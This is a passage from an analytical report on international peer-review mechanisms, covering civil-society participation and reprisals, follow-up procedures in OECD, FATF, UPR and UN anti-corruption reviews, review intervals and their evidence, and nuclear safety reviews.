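Some groups that ask to be heard are not independent. A government can set up or fund organisations that praise its record, then have them submit shadow reports and fill the meeting room. Letting the government choose who attends makes this worse, because it will pick these groups first. Under open rules, reviewers at least hear from independent groups too. They can also ask every group who funds it, and judge submissions by their evidence rather than by how many of them agree.

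Even honest groups may represent few people. Nobody elected them, and those with the time and money to write to reviewers in Geneva or Paris may care about different things from villagers who pay bribes at a clinic. This matters more when a group tells reviewers which problems are most important than when it supplies facts, such as whether anyone answers a whistleblower hotline, because the facts don't depend on how many members the group has.

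The most serious objection is that governments punish people who speak to international bodies. Algeria banned one of its oldest human rights organisations, accusing it of submitting false information to the UN. *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations* (Steinert and Smidt, 2025) examines what happens after UN human rights experts write to a government about a complaint. These letters are public and name the people and organisations concerned.

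Governments that are becoming more repressive also attract more complaints, so researchers making a simple comparison could mistake the cause for the effect. Steinert and Smidt addressed this by using staff turnover. Newly appointed experts send fewer letters while they learn the job, regardless of what is happening in any particular country. In this version of the analysis, one additional letter to a government increased repression of civil society by 6.5 per cent of a standard deviation. However, the number of new experts each year is the same for every country, so anything else that made the same years worse for campaigners worldwide could distort the estimate.

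A survey covered 66 of the 485 organisations named in letters to 15 governments. Many said that their relations with the government had deteriorated since the complaint, and very few reported an improvement. The statistical results were less consistent. The preferred version of the analysis showed a large deterioration, but some others showed no significant one. An analysis of news reports from India also found more repression of organisations after they took part. The backlash occurred in democracies as well as autocracies.

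A shadow report on a country's bribery laws is probably less dangerous to submit than a complaint about torture, because it need not name any victims. But publishing the report, as the Inter-American reviews do, reveals who wrote it. Reviewers can instead accept evidence in confidence or let an international organisation submit it on behalf of a local one. But the government cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and a group that stays anonymous cannot easily campaign on the result.

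Officials may also speak less candidly when campaigners are listening. Carraro and Jongen's findings on the UPR give this worry some support, but they concern sessions that anyone can watch. The worry justifies keeping outsiders out of some conversations, but reviews can still use their evidence. Reviewers can meet a union and the prosecutors separately, and a closed plenary can discuss written evidence from outsiders.

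### Where groups cannot operate freely

Relatives of Algerians who disappeared in the 1990s have tried several of these routes. Their organisation, the Collective of Families of the Disappeared in Algeria, has filed 15 complaints with the Human Rights Committee. The UN's background document for a later UPR of Algeria listed 24 rulings against the country since 2012, most of them on disappearances. In 2017, Luxembourg recommended that Algeria carry out the committee's decisions. The organisation's spokesperson told Schoner that the filings anger the government. But a 2021 Al Jazeera article that Schoner quotes reported that the government had implemented none of the 44 decisions on Algerian cases.

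The families got their evidence into the review, and another government based a recommendation on it. But the families lacked enough influence at home to make their own government act on the recommendation. In a freer country, newspapers would report it, opposition politicians would ask the minister about it, and lawyers would cite it in court. A government that controls the press and can ban organisations can prevent most of this without breaking the review's rules on access.

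In the most closed countries, reviewers may not get the evidence at all. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR 2021) found a "striking lack" of reported reprisals from countries known to restrict civil society severely. The most likely explanation is that people there are too frightened to contact the UN or to report what happened when they did. If reviewers take a lack of submissions to mean that there are no problems, the most repressive governments will benefit. Schoner's study cannot show whether outside groups make a difference in such places, because it covers only states that agreed to accept complaints, and North Korea, for instance, never did.

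Exiles and international organisations can publish some of what people inside the country cannot, but they may also face reprisals. ISHR describes an activist who left Hong Kong and continued to raise concerns with governments and the UN. The authorities issued a warrant for her arrest, cancelled her passport and offered a reward for information about her, and the threats extended to her family.

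## Following up recommendations between reviews

Where campaigners cannot press a government to act on a recommendation, the reviewers may be the only people who ask about it again, and a follow-up procedure requires them to do so. For example, New Zealand's next report to the Working Group on Bribery is due in December 2026, two years after the group adopted its latest recommendations.

A complete follow-up procedure has a deadline, a report from the government, a check by someone else and a consequence for doing too little. Suppose reviewers tell a country to protect people who report bribery. A deadline stops the government from promising a bill indefinitely, and a check stops it from describing a stalled bill as progress. Without a consequence, the government could send in much the same report every time. Several reviews lack at least one of these parts.

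### Two years or more than ten

In Phase 4 of the OECD bribery reviews, the secretariat reminds the government of its recommendations within a year, and the government reports in writing within two years. Under the OECD (2019) guide to this phase, the government must respond to every recommendation. If it has not acted on one, it must explain why and say what it plans to do and when. The examiners and the secretariat then draft an assessment, and the plenary decides whether the country has implemented each recommendation fully, partly or not at all. The government's report goes online, preceded by the group's conclusions. The United States followed this schedule, with a review report in October 2020 and a follow-up in October 2022 (OECD, 2022).

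Recommendations can go unchecked for much longer in the Inter-American reviews. Each round covers a different part of the convention and also checks recommendations from an earlier round. Carraro and Jongen note that the sixth round, which began in March 2020, followed up the third, which began in 2008. The timeline below uses these two starting dates for the Inter-American reviews.

| Time after the recommendation | OECD bribery reviews | Inter-American reviews |
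|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The secretariat sends a reminder | No scheduled check |
| 2 years | The government reports and the plenary grades each recommendation | No scheduled check |
| 3 to 11 years | The next full review, usually after five to eight years, takes up whatever is still open | Rounds on other topics check older recommendations |
| About 12 years | Another full review may have begun | The government reports on the recommendation and the committee of experts assesses it |

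After 12 years, the officials who received the recommendation have probably changed jobs, and parliament may have replaced the relevant law. The government also has little reason to hurry.

A short follow-up deadline suits changes to laws better than changes in conduct. The OECD Working Group had to grade New Zealand's company liability clause only four months after it passed, too early to see it in use. The OECD reviews partly solve this by listing "issues for follow-up" alongside the recommendations. The government has to report any relevant developments on these issues, so the group can return to them as cases come in.

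Follow-up intervals differ in other reviews. GRECO gives governments 18 months to report, according to the UNCAC Coalition, and can re-examine outstanding recommendations within another 18 months. The Global Forum, which reviews the exchange of tax information, asks for a report every year while any recommendation is open. This gives governments a small incentive to act, because they can stop reporting once they have addressed every recommendation.

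### FATF's new deadline

FATF began its current round of reviews in 2024 with a stricter follow-up procedure. Countries now have three years after a review to fix their deficiencies. FATF warns that if they fail, they will automatically face further measures, which may include a public statement of concern.

Each review now produces a list of Key Recommended Actions, normally no more than two or three for each outcome on which the country did poorly. The FATF president sends the list to the responsible minister, and the country's head of delegation gets a reminder every year until follow-up ends. This may help to reach officials in ministries that send nobody to the meetings. Jongen heard that these officials may hardly notice the pressure.

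How closely other countries check the actions depends on the original ratings. The table gives the main thresholds in the version of the FATF procedures published before the round began.

| Type of follow-up | Which countries | First report | Who assesses progress on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Those below the thresholds for the other two | After about three years | The government itself |
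| Enhanced | Five or more "partially compliant" ratings, one "non-compliant" rating, "moderate" effectiveness on six of the 11 outcomes, or "low" on one | After about three years | Experts, as in the original review |
| Review by a special FATF group | Fifteen or more ratings of "partially compliant" or "non-compliant", or "low" effectiveness on six outcomes | After about one year | A group of members responsible for the region |

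A country can also enter enhanced follow-up because of a single "partially compliant" rating on one of six core recommendations.

Regular follow-up relies heavily on the government's honesty. Other members receive the government's report on effectiveness, but experts do not analyse it. If the government admits that it has not largely completed all its key actions, the plenary may order a closer examination. A government that exaggerates its progress could therefore face less scrutiny than one that tells the truth. FATF accepts this risk for countries that did well in their reviews, presumably because experts' time is scarce.

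In enhanced follow-up, experts rate each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed, and the plenary must apply further measures if any action is rated below "largely". In regular follow-up, the plenary can choose whether to apply them.

The special group monitors the countries with the worst results, which can lead to FATF putting them on its public lists. It normally takes on only countries with a financial sector of at least $5 billion. A smaller country with equally bad ratings usually reports after three years instead of one, because FATF prioritizes countries that could do more damage to the international financial system. A country can also come before the group if its review is not published on time, so a government cannot avoid follow-up by withholding the report.

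The procedure is too new to have produced results. On the normal schedule, Austria, Italy and Singapore, for example, would report back around 2029.

### Voluntary reports to the UN

A government in the UPR may submit a voluntary mid-term report on what it has done since its review. In 2020, Carraro and Jongen found no system for follow-up monitoring in the UPR. The main check comes at the next review, when other governments can raise the same problems again, though a state that made a recommendation may have lost interest in it by then. No plenary grades the recommendations between reviews. UPR Info, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, works with local partners in a few countries on strategies for carrying out recommendations. This may help willing governments but puts little pressure on others.

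The UN's anti-corruption reviews had no systematic follow-up in 2020, and still had none when Adams, Diny and Puri interviewed officials and campaigners about possible reforms for *How to make the UN Convention against Corruption's Implementation Review Mechanism* (2024). The original rules provided for the next phase of reviews to cover progress on earlier recommendations, but did not specify how.

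The resolution that states adopted in Doha in December 2025 goes somewhat further. The next phase of reviews, from 2027, will cover what governments have done about earlier findings and how those measures work in practice. However, the UNCAC Coalition points out that governments can choose which examples of results to share. The resolution also asks them to report progress on a standard form before each conference of the member states. The form should make reports easier to compare, but reporting is voluntary.

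For some recommendations, the first systematic check will come even later than in the Inter-American reviews. The next phase will cover topics in the same order as the last, starting with criminal law and international cooperation. A country that received recommendations on its criminal law in 2011 will therefore have waited at least 16 years. Recommendations on preventing corruption and recovering stolen assets will be checked in the second half of the phase, which should begin about five years after the first if the reviews stay on schedule.

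Adams and colleagues proposed that UN reviewers grade each earlier recommendation as fully, partly or not implemented, as the OECD and GRECO do. They considered some of the more forceful OECD and FATF measures unsuitable for a UN review that is meant to be non-punitive. Officials also told them that rigid reporting requirements were a burden. A single civil servant usually handles a country's whole UN review and may also report to other bodies on similar laws. A follow-up report takes time that this official could spend on the reform, which is a good reason to keep the form short and accept answers already given to another review.

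### What the implementation records show

Voluntary reporting can still achieve high participation. According to Carraro and Jongen, 145 of the 169 states in the UN corruption reviews (86 per cent) had given some information about their progress after a review by September 2019. That figure includes states whether or not they had carried out their recommendations, or even reported on all of them.

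The figure is less impressive given how states provided the information. Of the 169 states, 29 per cent sent a diplomatic note and 19 per cent made a statement at a meeting. A further 38 per cent mentioned their progress during a later review or while receiving technical assistance. One sentence about a new anti-corruption agency in a speech could count as much as a detailed account of every recommendation, and nobody systematically checked either.

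States made more specific claims at the Doha conference. The UNCAC Coalition's *UNCAC CoSP11 Plenary Discussion* lists several countries that reported changing their laws alongside their reviews or because of them. Botswana, Gabon and Senegal mentioned whistleblower protection, and Mali and Peru mentioned rules for confiscating assets without a criminal conviction. Outsiders could at least look up these changes. But laws changed alongside a review might have passed anyway, and governments have good reason to credit the review when speaking to the body that runs it.

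The tax transparency reviews provide better evidence because reviewers, not governments, decide the ratings. By April 2020, the Global Forum had rated 62 jurisdictions twice. The second rating was better for 12, worse for 13 and the same for 37, even though jurisdictions had to report every year on any recommendation still open.

The figures show that ratings do not steadily improve from one review to the next, but they do not show that annual reporting fails. Of the 126 jurisdictions with a rating in 2020, 109 were "compliant" or "largely compliant", so most had little or no room to rise. A country could also fix four of its five weaknesses, for example, and still receive the same rating. A stricter second review could also hide an improvement.

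### Separating follow-up from the rest of the review

None of these records has a comparison group, so they cannot show how much follow-up adds. The comparative estimates of the OECD bribery reviews do not isolate its effect either, because the reviewed countries received follow-up together with all the other features.

Crippa and colleagues found no measurable fall in bribery from Phase 2, although its reviews also had follow-up. This suggests that follow-up was not enough to produce one, but it could still have been necessary for the effect of Phase 3.

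FATF's thresholds could make a better test possible. A country with four "partially compliant" ratings can stay in regular follow-up, while one with a fifth moves to enhanced follow-up. Two such countries may have almost equally good laws, yet experts will check only one country's progress on effectiveness. A researcher could therefore estimate:

effect of closer follow-up = (later progress of countries just over the threshold) − (later progress of countries just under it)

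Comparing countries just above and below the threshold would require an independent measure of progress, because governments in regular follow-up assess their own effectiveness and may rate themselves too generously. The estimate would also be wrong if better-connected governments used their influence to get below the threshold, and it would probably be imprecise because few countries will be close to it. But it would compare countries under the same standard and the same kind of review, which the existing estimates do not.

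Without such a test, the case for follow-up rests mainly on participants' views and individual examples. Carraro and Jongen consider follow-up crucial because governments otherwise give reforms lower priority once the reviewers have left. This explanation is plausible and fits the history of New Zealand's company liability clause, though the timing there may also have depended partly on a suitable bill being available.

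### Easy recommendations and paper reforms

Follow-up may also push governments towards the wrong reforms. Suppose a country receives ten recommendations: eight on guidance, training and paperwork, one on a new law, and one on investigating more cases. An official who has to report in two years will naturally start with the eight. The country can then announce that it has implemented 80 per cent of its recommendations without opening any new investigations.

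FATF's current procedure makes this harder by requiring progress on every key action. The difference is easiest to see as two scoring rules:

simple count = recommendations implemented ÷ recommendations received

FATF's test = whether the country has at least "largely addressed" every key action

If investigating more cases is a key action, the country in the example scores 80 per cent on the simple count but fails FATF's test. However, the test is only as demanding as the assessors' list of key actions. If they ask for a new unit or a national strategy instead of more investigations, the government can pass with formal changes that make little difference in practice.

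Another rule prevents governments from getting credit for promises. FATF counts only measures that are in force by the deadline for submitting information, with a narrow exception for laws that parliament has passed and that will take effect before the plenary meets. A bill still in committee doesn't count, even if the government expects it to pass. OECD reviewers ask about plans, but they too grade what the country has done.

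A government may also pass a law, get a good grade and then stop applying the law. Both reviews allow for this. FATF can demand a new report if a country's laws or effectiveness become significantly worse, for instance because a court has weakened investigators' powers. The Working Group can reopen an old grade after a major change in a country's laws, institutions or operations. The follow-up report on the United States dates from October 2022, more than two years before President Trump froze enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, so the report's grades may no longer describe what prosecutors do. The rules let the Working Group ask for a new account before the next full review.

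One FATF rule still favours changing laws over putting them into practice. Between full reviews, a country can get better ratings for its laws, but its 11 effectiveness ratings can't change, even though experts may conclude that it has addressed its key actions on effectiveness. The rule is there because judging effectiveness properly takes a visit and a large team, which is a sensible reason. But it gives a finance minister who wants visible progress before an election more reason to amend a law than to train investigators, even though legal reforms matter less on their own.

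### Escalation

Graded escalation deals with these problems by basing consequences on the most important failures. Under the OECD's Phase 4 guide, a country that neglects a recommendation on a core matter must submit extra reports by a fixed date, however many minor recommendations it has carried out. If it still does too little, the Working Group can order a repeat evaluation, known as Phase 4bis. This concentrates on the most serious deficiencies and may include another visit, ideally by the same examiners. The group can also order a repeat evaluation when poor attendance at the first visit has prevented the examiners from reaching a judgement, which is why Ireland had a second visit in an earlier phase.

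The guide lists eleven further measures for countries that continue to neglect recommendations. Most of the milder ones stay between governments. The group can ask for a report at every meeting, appoint a few members to monitor the country, write to the minister or send a delegation to meet senior officials. Other measures are public. The group can put a neglected recommendation on an online list of high priorities or issue a formal statement of concern. It can also advise that weak enforcement may justify extra checks on companies from that country, but only after privately warning the government. That measure comes closest to a penalty, because it could cost exporters business and give them a reason to lobby for enforcement.

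Starting with milder steps makes sense when reviewers do not know why a government has failed to act. A minister may never have seen the recommendation, and a letter could be enough. Lack of capacity is harder to fix with pressure. In their first ten years, the UN corruption reviews identified close to 4,000 needs for technical assistance across 108 countries, according to Carraro and Jongen. Some governments may ask for help to excuse a lack of effort, but a public warning will not give a country the trained investigators it lacks. The OECD's list therefore also includes technical missions to discuss with the responsible officials how to carry out the convention.

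Escalation only works if the members are willing to use it. The Working Group can take measures in any order and invent new ones, so it can choose whatever seems most likely to persuade a particular government to act. But this flexibility makes it difficult for a government to predict the consequences of inaction, and it lets the country's allies argue for another letter instead of a public statement. FATF's numerical thresholds leave less room for such bargaining after the ratings are final. They also give countries more reason to contest individual ratings, since a country with five "partially compliant" ratings may be able to avoid enhanced follow-up by getting one raised.

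## How often states are reviewed

Follow-up mostly covers problems that reviewers have already found. Reviewers usually don't examine new ones until the next full review. The Working Group on Bribery reviewed New Zealand in 2002, 2006, 2013 and 2024, so the gap between reviews grew from four years to seven and then to eleven.

Other reviews take place more often. The table gives the time between the start of one full review and the start of the next. The figure for the UN corruption reviews is an average for their first two rounds, assuming that the next phase starts in 2027 as planned.

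| Review | Time between full reviews | Visit to the country |
|---|---|---|
| OECD reviews of some tax rules | 1 year | None |
| UPR | 4 years at first, now about 4.6 | None |
| Inter-American corruption reviews | About 4 years | Standard |
| OECD bribery reviews | Usually 5 to 8 years | 2 to 4 days |
| FATF | About 6 years planned for the current round | About 3 weeks |
| UN corruption reviews | About 8.5 years | Optional |

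### What sets the interval

The OECD can review some tax rules every year because its staff do most of the work at their desks. Judging how well a country's police and prosecutors do their jobs takes more people and usually a visit, so the number of available reviewers limits how often it can happen:

reviews a year = members ÷ years in the cycle

reviewers needed a year = reviews a year × people on each team

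The first cycle of the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) had to cover 192 countries in four years, or 48 a year, so the Human Rights Council held three sessions a year and reviewed 16 countries in each. It later cut the number to 14 a session, or 42 a year, so covering today's 193 UN members takes about 4.6 years. Each review needs three Council members to compile the recommendations, which makes 126 assignments a year for 47 members. That averages fewer than three each, and the work is fairly light.

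If the UN instead sent each country a team of five for three weeks, as FATF does, it would need 210 assessors a year. They would spend a total of 630 working weeks abroad, not counting the time needed to write reports. If governments could spare only 60 assessors a year, a full cycle would take 16 years.

A larger membership does not necessarily make this harder, because every new member can also supply reviewers. If all members contribute equally, the number of members cancels out:

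reviewers each member supplies a year = team size ÷ years in the cycle

With teams of five and a five-year cycle, each member has to supply one reviewer a year, whether the organisation has 40 members or 190. But small and poor countries often can't spare anyone, so the others have to send more. The work of the secretariat and the plenary, however, grows with membership. A plenary that spends half a day on each report needs about four days a year for 46 members on a six-year cycle, and 16 days for 193. Large organisations therefore have a practical reason to skip country-by-country debates, as the UN corruption reviews do, even though these debates seem to be an important source of peer pressure. Funding matters too, because it pays for the secretariat's staff and for travel.

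### How delays stretch a cycle

A timetable gives only the planned interval. The real one depends on how many reviews the organisation finishes:

actual cycle = members ÷ reviews finished a year

The UN corruption reviews would have to cover about 37 countries a year to complete a round of 187 in five years. At 22 a year, a round takes eight and a half years, which is roughly how long it has taken. Each round covers only half of the convention, so reviewers need two rounds to return to the same topic.

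Delays also cause further delays. An expert who is still exchanging drafts with one government has less time for the next review, and a report that is several years late may need updating before anyone can approve it.

Reviews can also be delayed when committees rely on governments to report on themselves, because some governments report late or not at all. The Convention against Torture requires a report within a year of joining and then at least every four years. By the end of 2017, 25 of its 162 member states had never sent their first report (Creamer and Simmons 2019, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*). Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 states had a later report overdue, although the convention's committee had extended some of those deadlines. The committee has begun to review some countries without a report, which stops a government from postponing its first review indefinitely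 by sending nothing.

The UPR has kept to its timetable much better, probably because the session has a fixed date and the reviewed state does not have to agree to the recommendations. According to Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, Israel is the only state to have refused to appear on its assigned date, in January 2013, and it took part nine months later. Lane (2026), however, argues that several cases of non-cooperation and withdrawal have undermined the UPR's claim to be universal.

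### What repeated reviews did for torture

The best evidence that repetition matters comes from the committees on torture and on discrimination against women. Their procedure is similar to peer review, except that the reviewers are independent experts, so their record is evidence about repetition but not about review by peers.

Creamer and Simmons collected the reporting records of 154 states from 1988 to 2014. Of these, 53 had completed at least three rounds of reporting and review. They measured conduct with a score that combines evidence on torture, political killings, disappearances and other physical abuse. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and higher scores mean better protection.

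The main difficulty is that governments choose whether to report. Those that reported did not start out with better human rights records. But in *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), Creamer and Simmons found that governments were more likely to report if their neighbours did, if they were more committed to human rights and if they had stronger institutions. Greater commitment and stronger institutions could also reduce torture without any review.

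They dealt with this in two steps. First, they estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, population, political system, treaty commitments, past human rights record and previous reviews. Then they gave more weight to cases in which the state did something unlikely. In its simplest form:

weight = 1 ÷ estimated probability of what the state actually did

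Suppose the committee reviews 80 of 100 rich countries and 20 of 100 poor ones. Without weights, comparing reviewed with unreviewed countries would mostly compare rich with poor. With the weights, each reviewed rich country counts as 1.25 countries and each reviewed poor one as five, so rich and poor countries each count as 100 in total. The same happens among the unreviewed countries, so wealth no longer distorts the comparison.

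This also avoids a problem with controlling for factors such as democracy. If an earlier review helped make a country more democratic, controlling for democracy would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Creamer and Simmons estimate that one additional round of reporting and review raised a country's score by 0.235 two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian officers from the army and police. The effect of a single review, apart from the country's history of earlier ones, was only 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the analysis, not distinguishable at all. Creamer and Simmons measured scores after two years because laws and police practice rarely change immediately, but measuring after three or four years gave similar results.

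The weights can correct only for measured differences. A government's sincere desire to end torture, for example, is not in any dataset, but it may lead the government both to report more often and to treat prisoners better. Creamer and Simmons therefore calculated how large such a hidden difference would have to be to undermine their result. If reviewed countries would have scored about 0.1 higher even without review, the effect would no longer be statistically significant at the usual level. That difference is fairly modest, at less than half the estimated effect.

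### Women's rights

In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2018) also found a significant positive effect on women's rights. According to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania, where Simmons works, they read all 621 reports that governments sent to the committee between 1982 and 2014. They scored each report on how openly it admitted shortcomings and how well it responded to the committee's earlier comments. Similar results for two treaties make it less likely that the finding on torture is due to chance, but the same unmeasured differences between governments could bias both studies.

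The effects here also seem slow to appear. A background paper for the World Bank's 2012 report on gender equality found that change often became visible only over several reporting cycles, according to a summary by GSDRC, a development research service.

Repeated reviews do not guarantee progress, however. Mexican legislators cited the convention and the committee's recommendations more often than those elsewhere in Latin America, yet discrimination and violence against women remained a problem for the first twenty years after Mexico joined. *Women's Rights and Gender Equality* (Shanthosh, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of countries went backwards on gender equality between 2019 and 2022. The decline might have been worse without the reviews, but they did not prevent it.

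### Newspapers and parliaments

Creamer and Simmons think repeated reviews work largely through domestic politics. Each round gives campaigners a reason to write shadow reports, newspapers a story, and legislators an official document to quote. The torture committee has typically received more than five shadow reports for every government report.

A search of the three largest newspapers in each of 15 Latin American countries found that coverage of the torture committee peaked in the year of a review and stayed somewhat higher the year after. Venezuela reported irregularly, and its press barely mentioned the committee until the 2014 review, which produced 25 articles. Coverage was also thin in Brazil and Bolivia, which the committee reviewed much less often.

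Parliamentary records show that a recommendation can take years to become law. In 2009 the committee asked Chile to align its legal definition of torture with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill within four months and cited the recommendation, but the bill never passed the lower house. Ten deputies tried again in 2014, and Chile finally passed a law in 2016. By then legislators had dropped an article that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture.

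In 2004, the committee recommended that Argentina create a body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. Little happened until a related UN subcommittee visited in 2012. One senator then urged his colleagues to act quickly because the UN's representatives "will come again", and Argentina created the body that year. New Zealand's justice ministry similarly said it changed the law on company liability to prevent future criticism. These cases are among the clearest signs that officials think about the next review, which they would have no reason to do if states were reviewed only once.

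Creamer and Simmons chose these examples from a region with active campaigners and a fairly free press because their explanation was likely to apply there. They expect repeated reviews to achieve much less in stable autocracies, where people risk punishment for using the findings. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) adds that officials may learn from reporting and that regional courts and other bodies may draw on the committees' work. It documents these routes in many countries but does not test how much each contributes.

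### A lottery for review dates

The UPR allows a cleaner test of what happens when a state comes under review, because the timing was random for many states. In September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots for the order of the first cycle, with a fixed number of places for each region in every session. Schmidt, a political scientist at Cornell University, used this lottery in an August 2025 working paper to compare states under review in a given year with all the others, from 2008 to 2020.

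The lottery did not set every review date. A rule about Council membership fixed the year for 56 states, Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early, and the Council moved Haiti to the end of the cycle after its 2010 earthquake. Schmidt argues that the membership rule was unrelated to states' human rights records, and the reviewed and unreviewed states look similar on measures such as population and region.

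| Action by a government | Share of years without a review | Share of years with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Grants an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Starts prosecuting officials for abuses, after a year with no such cases | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Creates a truth commission to investigate past abuses | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Governments under review were also less likely to grant their own officials an amnesty for human rights violations. But the review had no detectable effect on torture, political killings or overall respect for human rights. The changes appeared only in the year of the review, not in the three years before or after.

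Schmidt concludes that governments take visible steps that will earn them praise and avoid steps that could uncover more evidence against them. A truth commission is risky in this way because nobody knows what it will find. The results fit this explanation, but some of the numbers are small. Governments created 28 truth commissions in years without a review and one in a year with a review. When Schmidt simulated thousands of alternative lotteries while keeping the dates of the 56 Council members fixed, the result for opposition amnesties held up, but the results for truth commissions and prosecutions became less certain.

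At its delayed review in October 2013, Israel announced that it would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Schmidt considers this the most direct example of the UPR's influence. However, the release was also part of an American-backed effort to build confidence with the Palestinians, so the review may have affected its timing more than the decision itself.

Schmidt found no effect on torture and Creamer and Simmons found one, but they could both be right. The UPR reviews almost every state equally often, so there is no group of rarely reviewed states for comparison. If several rounds slowly improved conduct everywhere, Schmidt's method would miss the improvement. Still, the lottery Schmidt used requires fewer assumptions than Creamer and Simmons's statistical weights, which is a reason for some caution about their more encouraging estimate.

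Repetition could also make governments more willing to cooperate with a review, even if their conduct stays the same. A 2018 article by Karolina Milewicz and Robert Goodin examined why states with poor human rights records cooperate with the UPR. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Inclusive Peer Review Process Sparks Cooperation Despite Poor Human Rights Records*, they attribute this cooperation to repeated engagement, which builds familiarity and trust, as well as to universal participation, an emphasis on discussion and direct contact between states. This is plausible, but the UPR has all of these features at once and applies them to every state, so it is hard to know how much repetition contributes.

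### Fatigue, overlap and shallow reports

More frequent reviews also mean more paperwork. The UN has nine core human rights treaties, each with its own committee. If every committee asked for a report every four years, a government that had joined all nine treaties would have to write more than two a year, in addition to its UPR report and any reviews of corruption, money laundering or tax.

Officials who are tired of reporting may copy old answers or stop sending reports. Creamer and Simmons (2020) take seriously the danger of fatigue and of reporting becoming an empty ritual, but they find that reports to the UN committees have become more thorough and more candid over time. This is some evidence against a general decline in quality, though it covers only the reports that were submitted, and the most exhausted governments may be among those that sent nothing.

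Regular reporting can also lead to better information, even if the first reports are poor. An American law required companies to disclose every year whether certain minerals they used came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. Most of the first reports were uninformative, and companies typically claimed that they could not tell. But some companies then began to trace their supplies, and auditors learned to certify mines as free of conflict. Companies face more pressure than states do, though, because domestic regulators can usually punish them for breaking the rules.

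Reviewers can get overloaded as well. In its first two cycles, the UPR produced an average of 150 recommendations per review, and each session with a government lasted three and a half hours, or 84 seconds per recommendation, including the government's replies. Holding these sessions twice as often would give governments more advice without making any of it more detailed. If the number of reviewers stays the same, halving the time between reviews halves the time they can spend on each one, and country visits are an obvious thing to cut.

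### Choosing an interval

No study has compared the same review at different intervals, so nobody knows which interval works best. The UPR's lottery changed when states had their first review, but not how often they were reviewed, and the Council later lengthened the cycle for every state at once. Creamer and Simmons estimated the effect of an additional review, but their main result does not show whether it would be better for a country to have its third review after nine years or after twenty. Delays in the UN corruption reviews create different intervals, but a government that takes nine years to finish probably differs in many other ways from one that takes three.

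How quickly states pass laws is a rough guide to how often to review them. Chile took seven years to act on its recommendation and Argentina eight, so full annual reviews would mostly have shown the same bill still pending. But if reviews are ten years apart, few of the responsible officials may still be in office for the next one. A reasonable compromise is to check simple rules every year by desk review and examine conduct every four to six years, with short progress reports in between. The four-to-six-year range is a judgement based on what is feasible for existing reviews.

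A large organisation could test whether more frequent reviews improve states' conduct by randomly assigning half its members to a review every four years and the other half to one every eight. It would need to measure conduct independently of the reviews, because more frequent reviews will also find more problems. The test would take at least eight years, and members on the shorter cycle might well object that this was unfair.

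## How nuclear and aviation safety reviews combine these features

Several nuclear safety reviews run side by side in the same country, at different intervals. Governments report to the other parties to a treaty about every three years, plant operators admit reviewers from outside the company every four, and a government can invite a team of foreign experts at any time. The rules on publication differ too. Reviewers need to see technical details and staff mistakes that a company would rather keep private, while people who live near a reactor want to know whether it is safe. Aviation has the same problem, but dealt with it by making a single audit compulsory and then gradually publishing more of the results.

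| Review | Who reviews | What the public can see | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | The other parties to the treaty | National reports, unless the government objects, and a summary of the meeting | The next meeting, about three years later |
| OSART missions to plants | Experts from other plants, regulators and technical organisations | The report after 90 days, unless the government objects | A visit after about 18 months |
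| IRRS missions to regulators | Senior regulators from other countries | Some reports, including those on Japan | A second mission, if the government asks for one |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | A team from outside the company | Almost nothing | A follow-up after two years and a new review after four |
| EU topical reviews | Experts from the participating countries | National reports, written answers and findings on each country | A national action plan |
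| Aviation audits | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | At least a one-page chart for each country | Continuous monitoring |

### Written questions between governments

The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in 1996. By April 2026 it had 98 parties, 37 of which had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the others send it questions. For the 2026 meeting, reports were due in September 2025, questions in December and answers in March. Delegates then met in Vienna for two weeks.

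The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety records 5,481 written questions, or about 56 for each party. Governments left only 79 unanswered. They had three months to reply, so officials could consult engineers and look up records, whereas a government's entire session in the Universal Periodic Review lasts three and a half hours.

In Vienna the parties split into seven groups of about 14, each with a mixture of countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and no plants. The groups met on five days, so each had to cover about three countries a day. Each group agrees its report on a country by consensus, which presumably lets the reviewed state resist wording it dislikes. In 2026 the groups recorded 229 instances of good practice or good performance, 164 "challenges" and 57 "suggestions", which is fewer than one suggestion for each of the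 79 parties that presented reports. The groups also judged countries differently, even though the parties had introduced checklists to make the groups' judgements more consistent.

Consensus also affects the meeting's summary. According to the French regulator's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*, delegates spent the last part of the second week agreeing on the summary. One dispute concerned the Zaporizhzhya plant in Ukraine, which Russia occupies. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government objected that Russia was trying to report on the plant when only Ukraine had the right to. The summary mentions only that "one Contracting Party" had lost control of an installation because of armed conflict, and a footnote refers readers to a separate report for the disagreement.

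Eleven parties did not attend and 13 sent no report. None of them operates a nuclear power plant, so this probably does little harm to safety. It is more worrying that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three parties that did not answer the questions put to them.

The evidence that the process works is mainly participants' opinions. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed parties to the convention, 30 of 32 respondents considered the review effective at encouraging countries to describe and acknowledge problems, though only 13 called it very effective. On accuracy, eight called it very effective and 18 somewhat effective. These answers are about the quality of national reports, but a country can accurately report a weakness for years without fixing it.

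### Inviting experts into a plant

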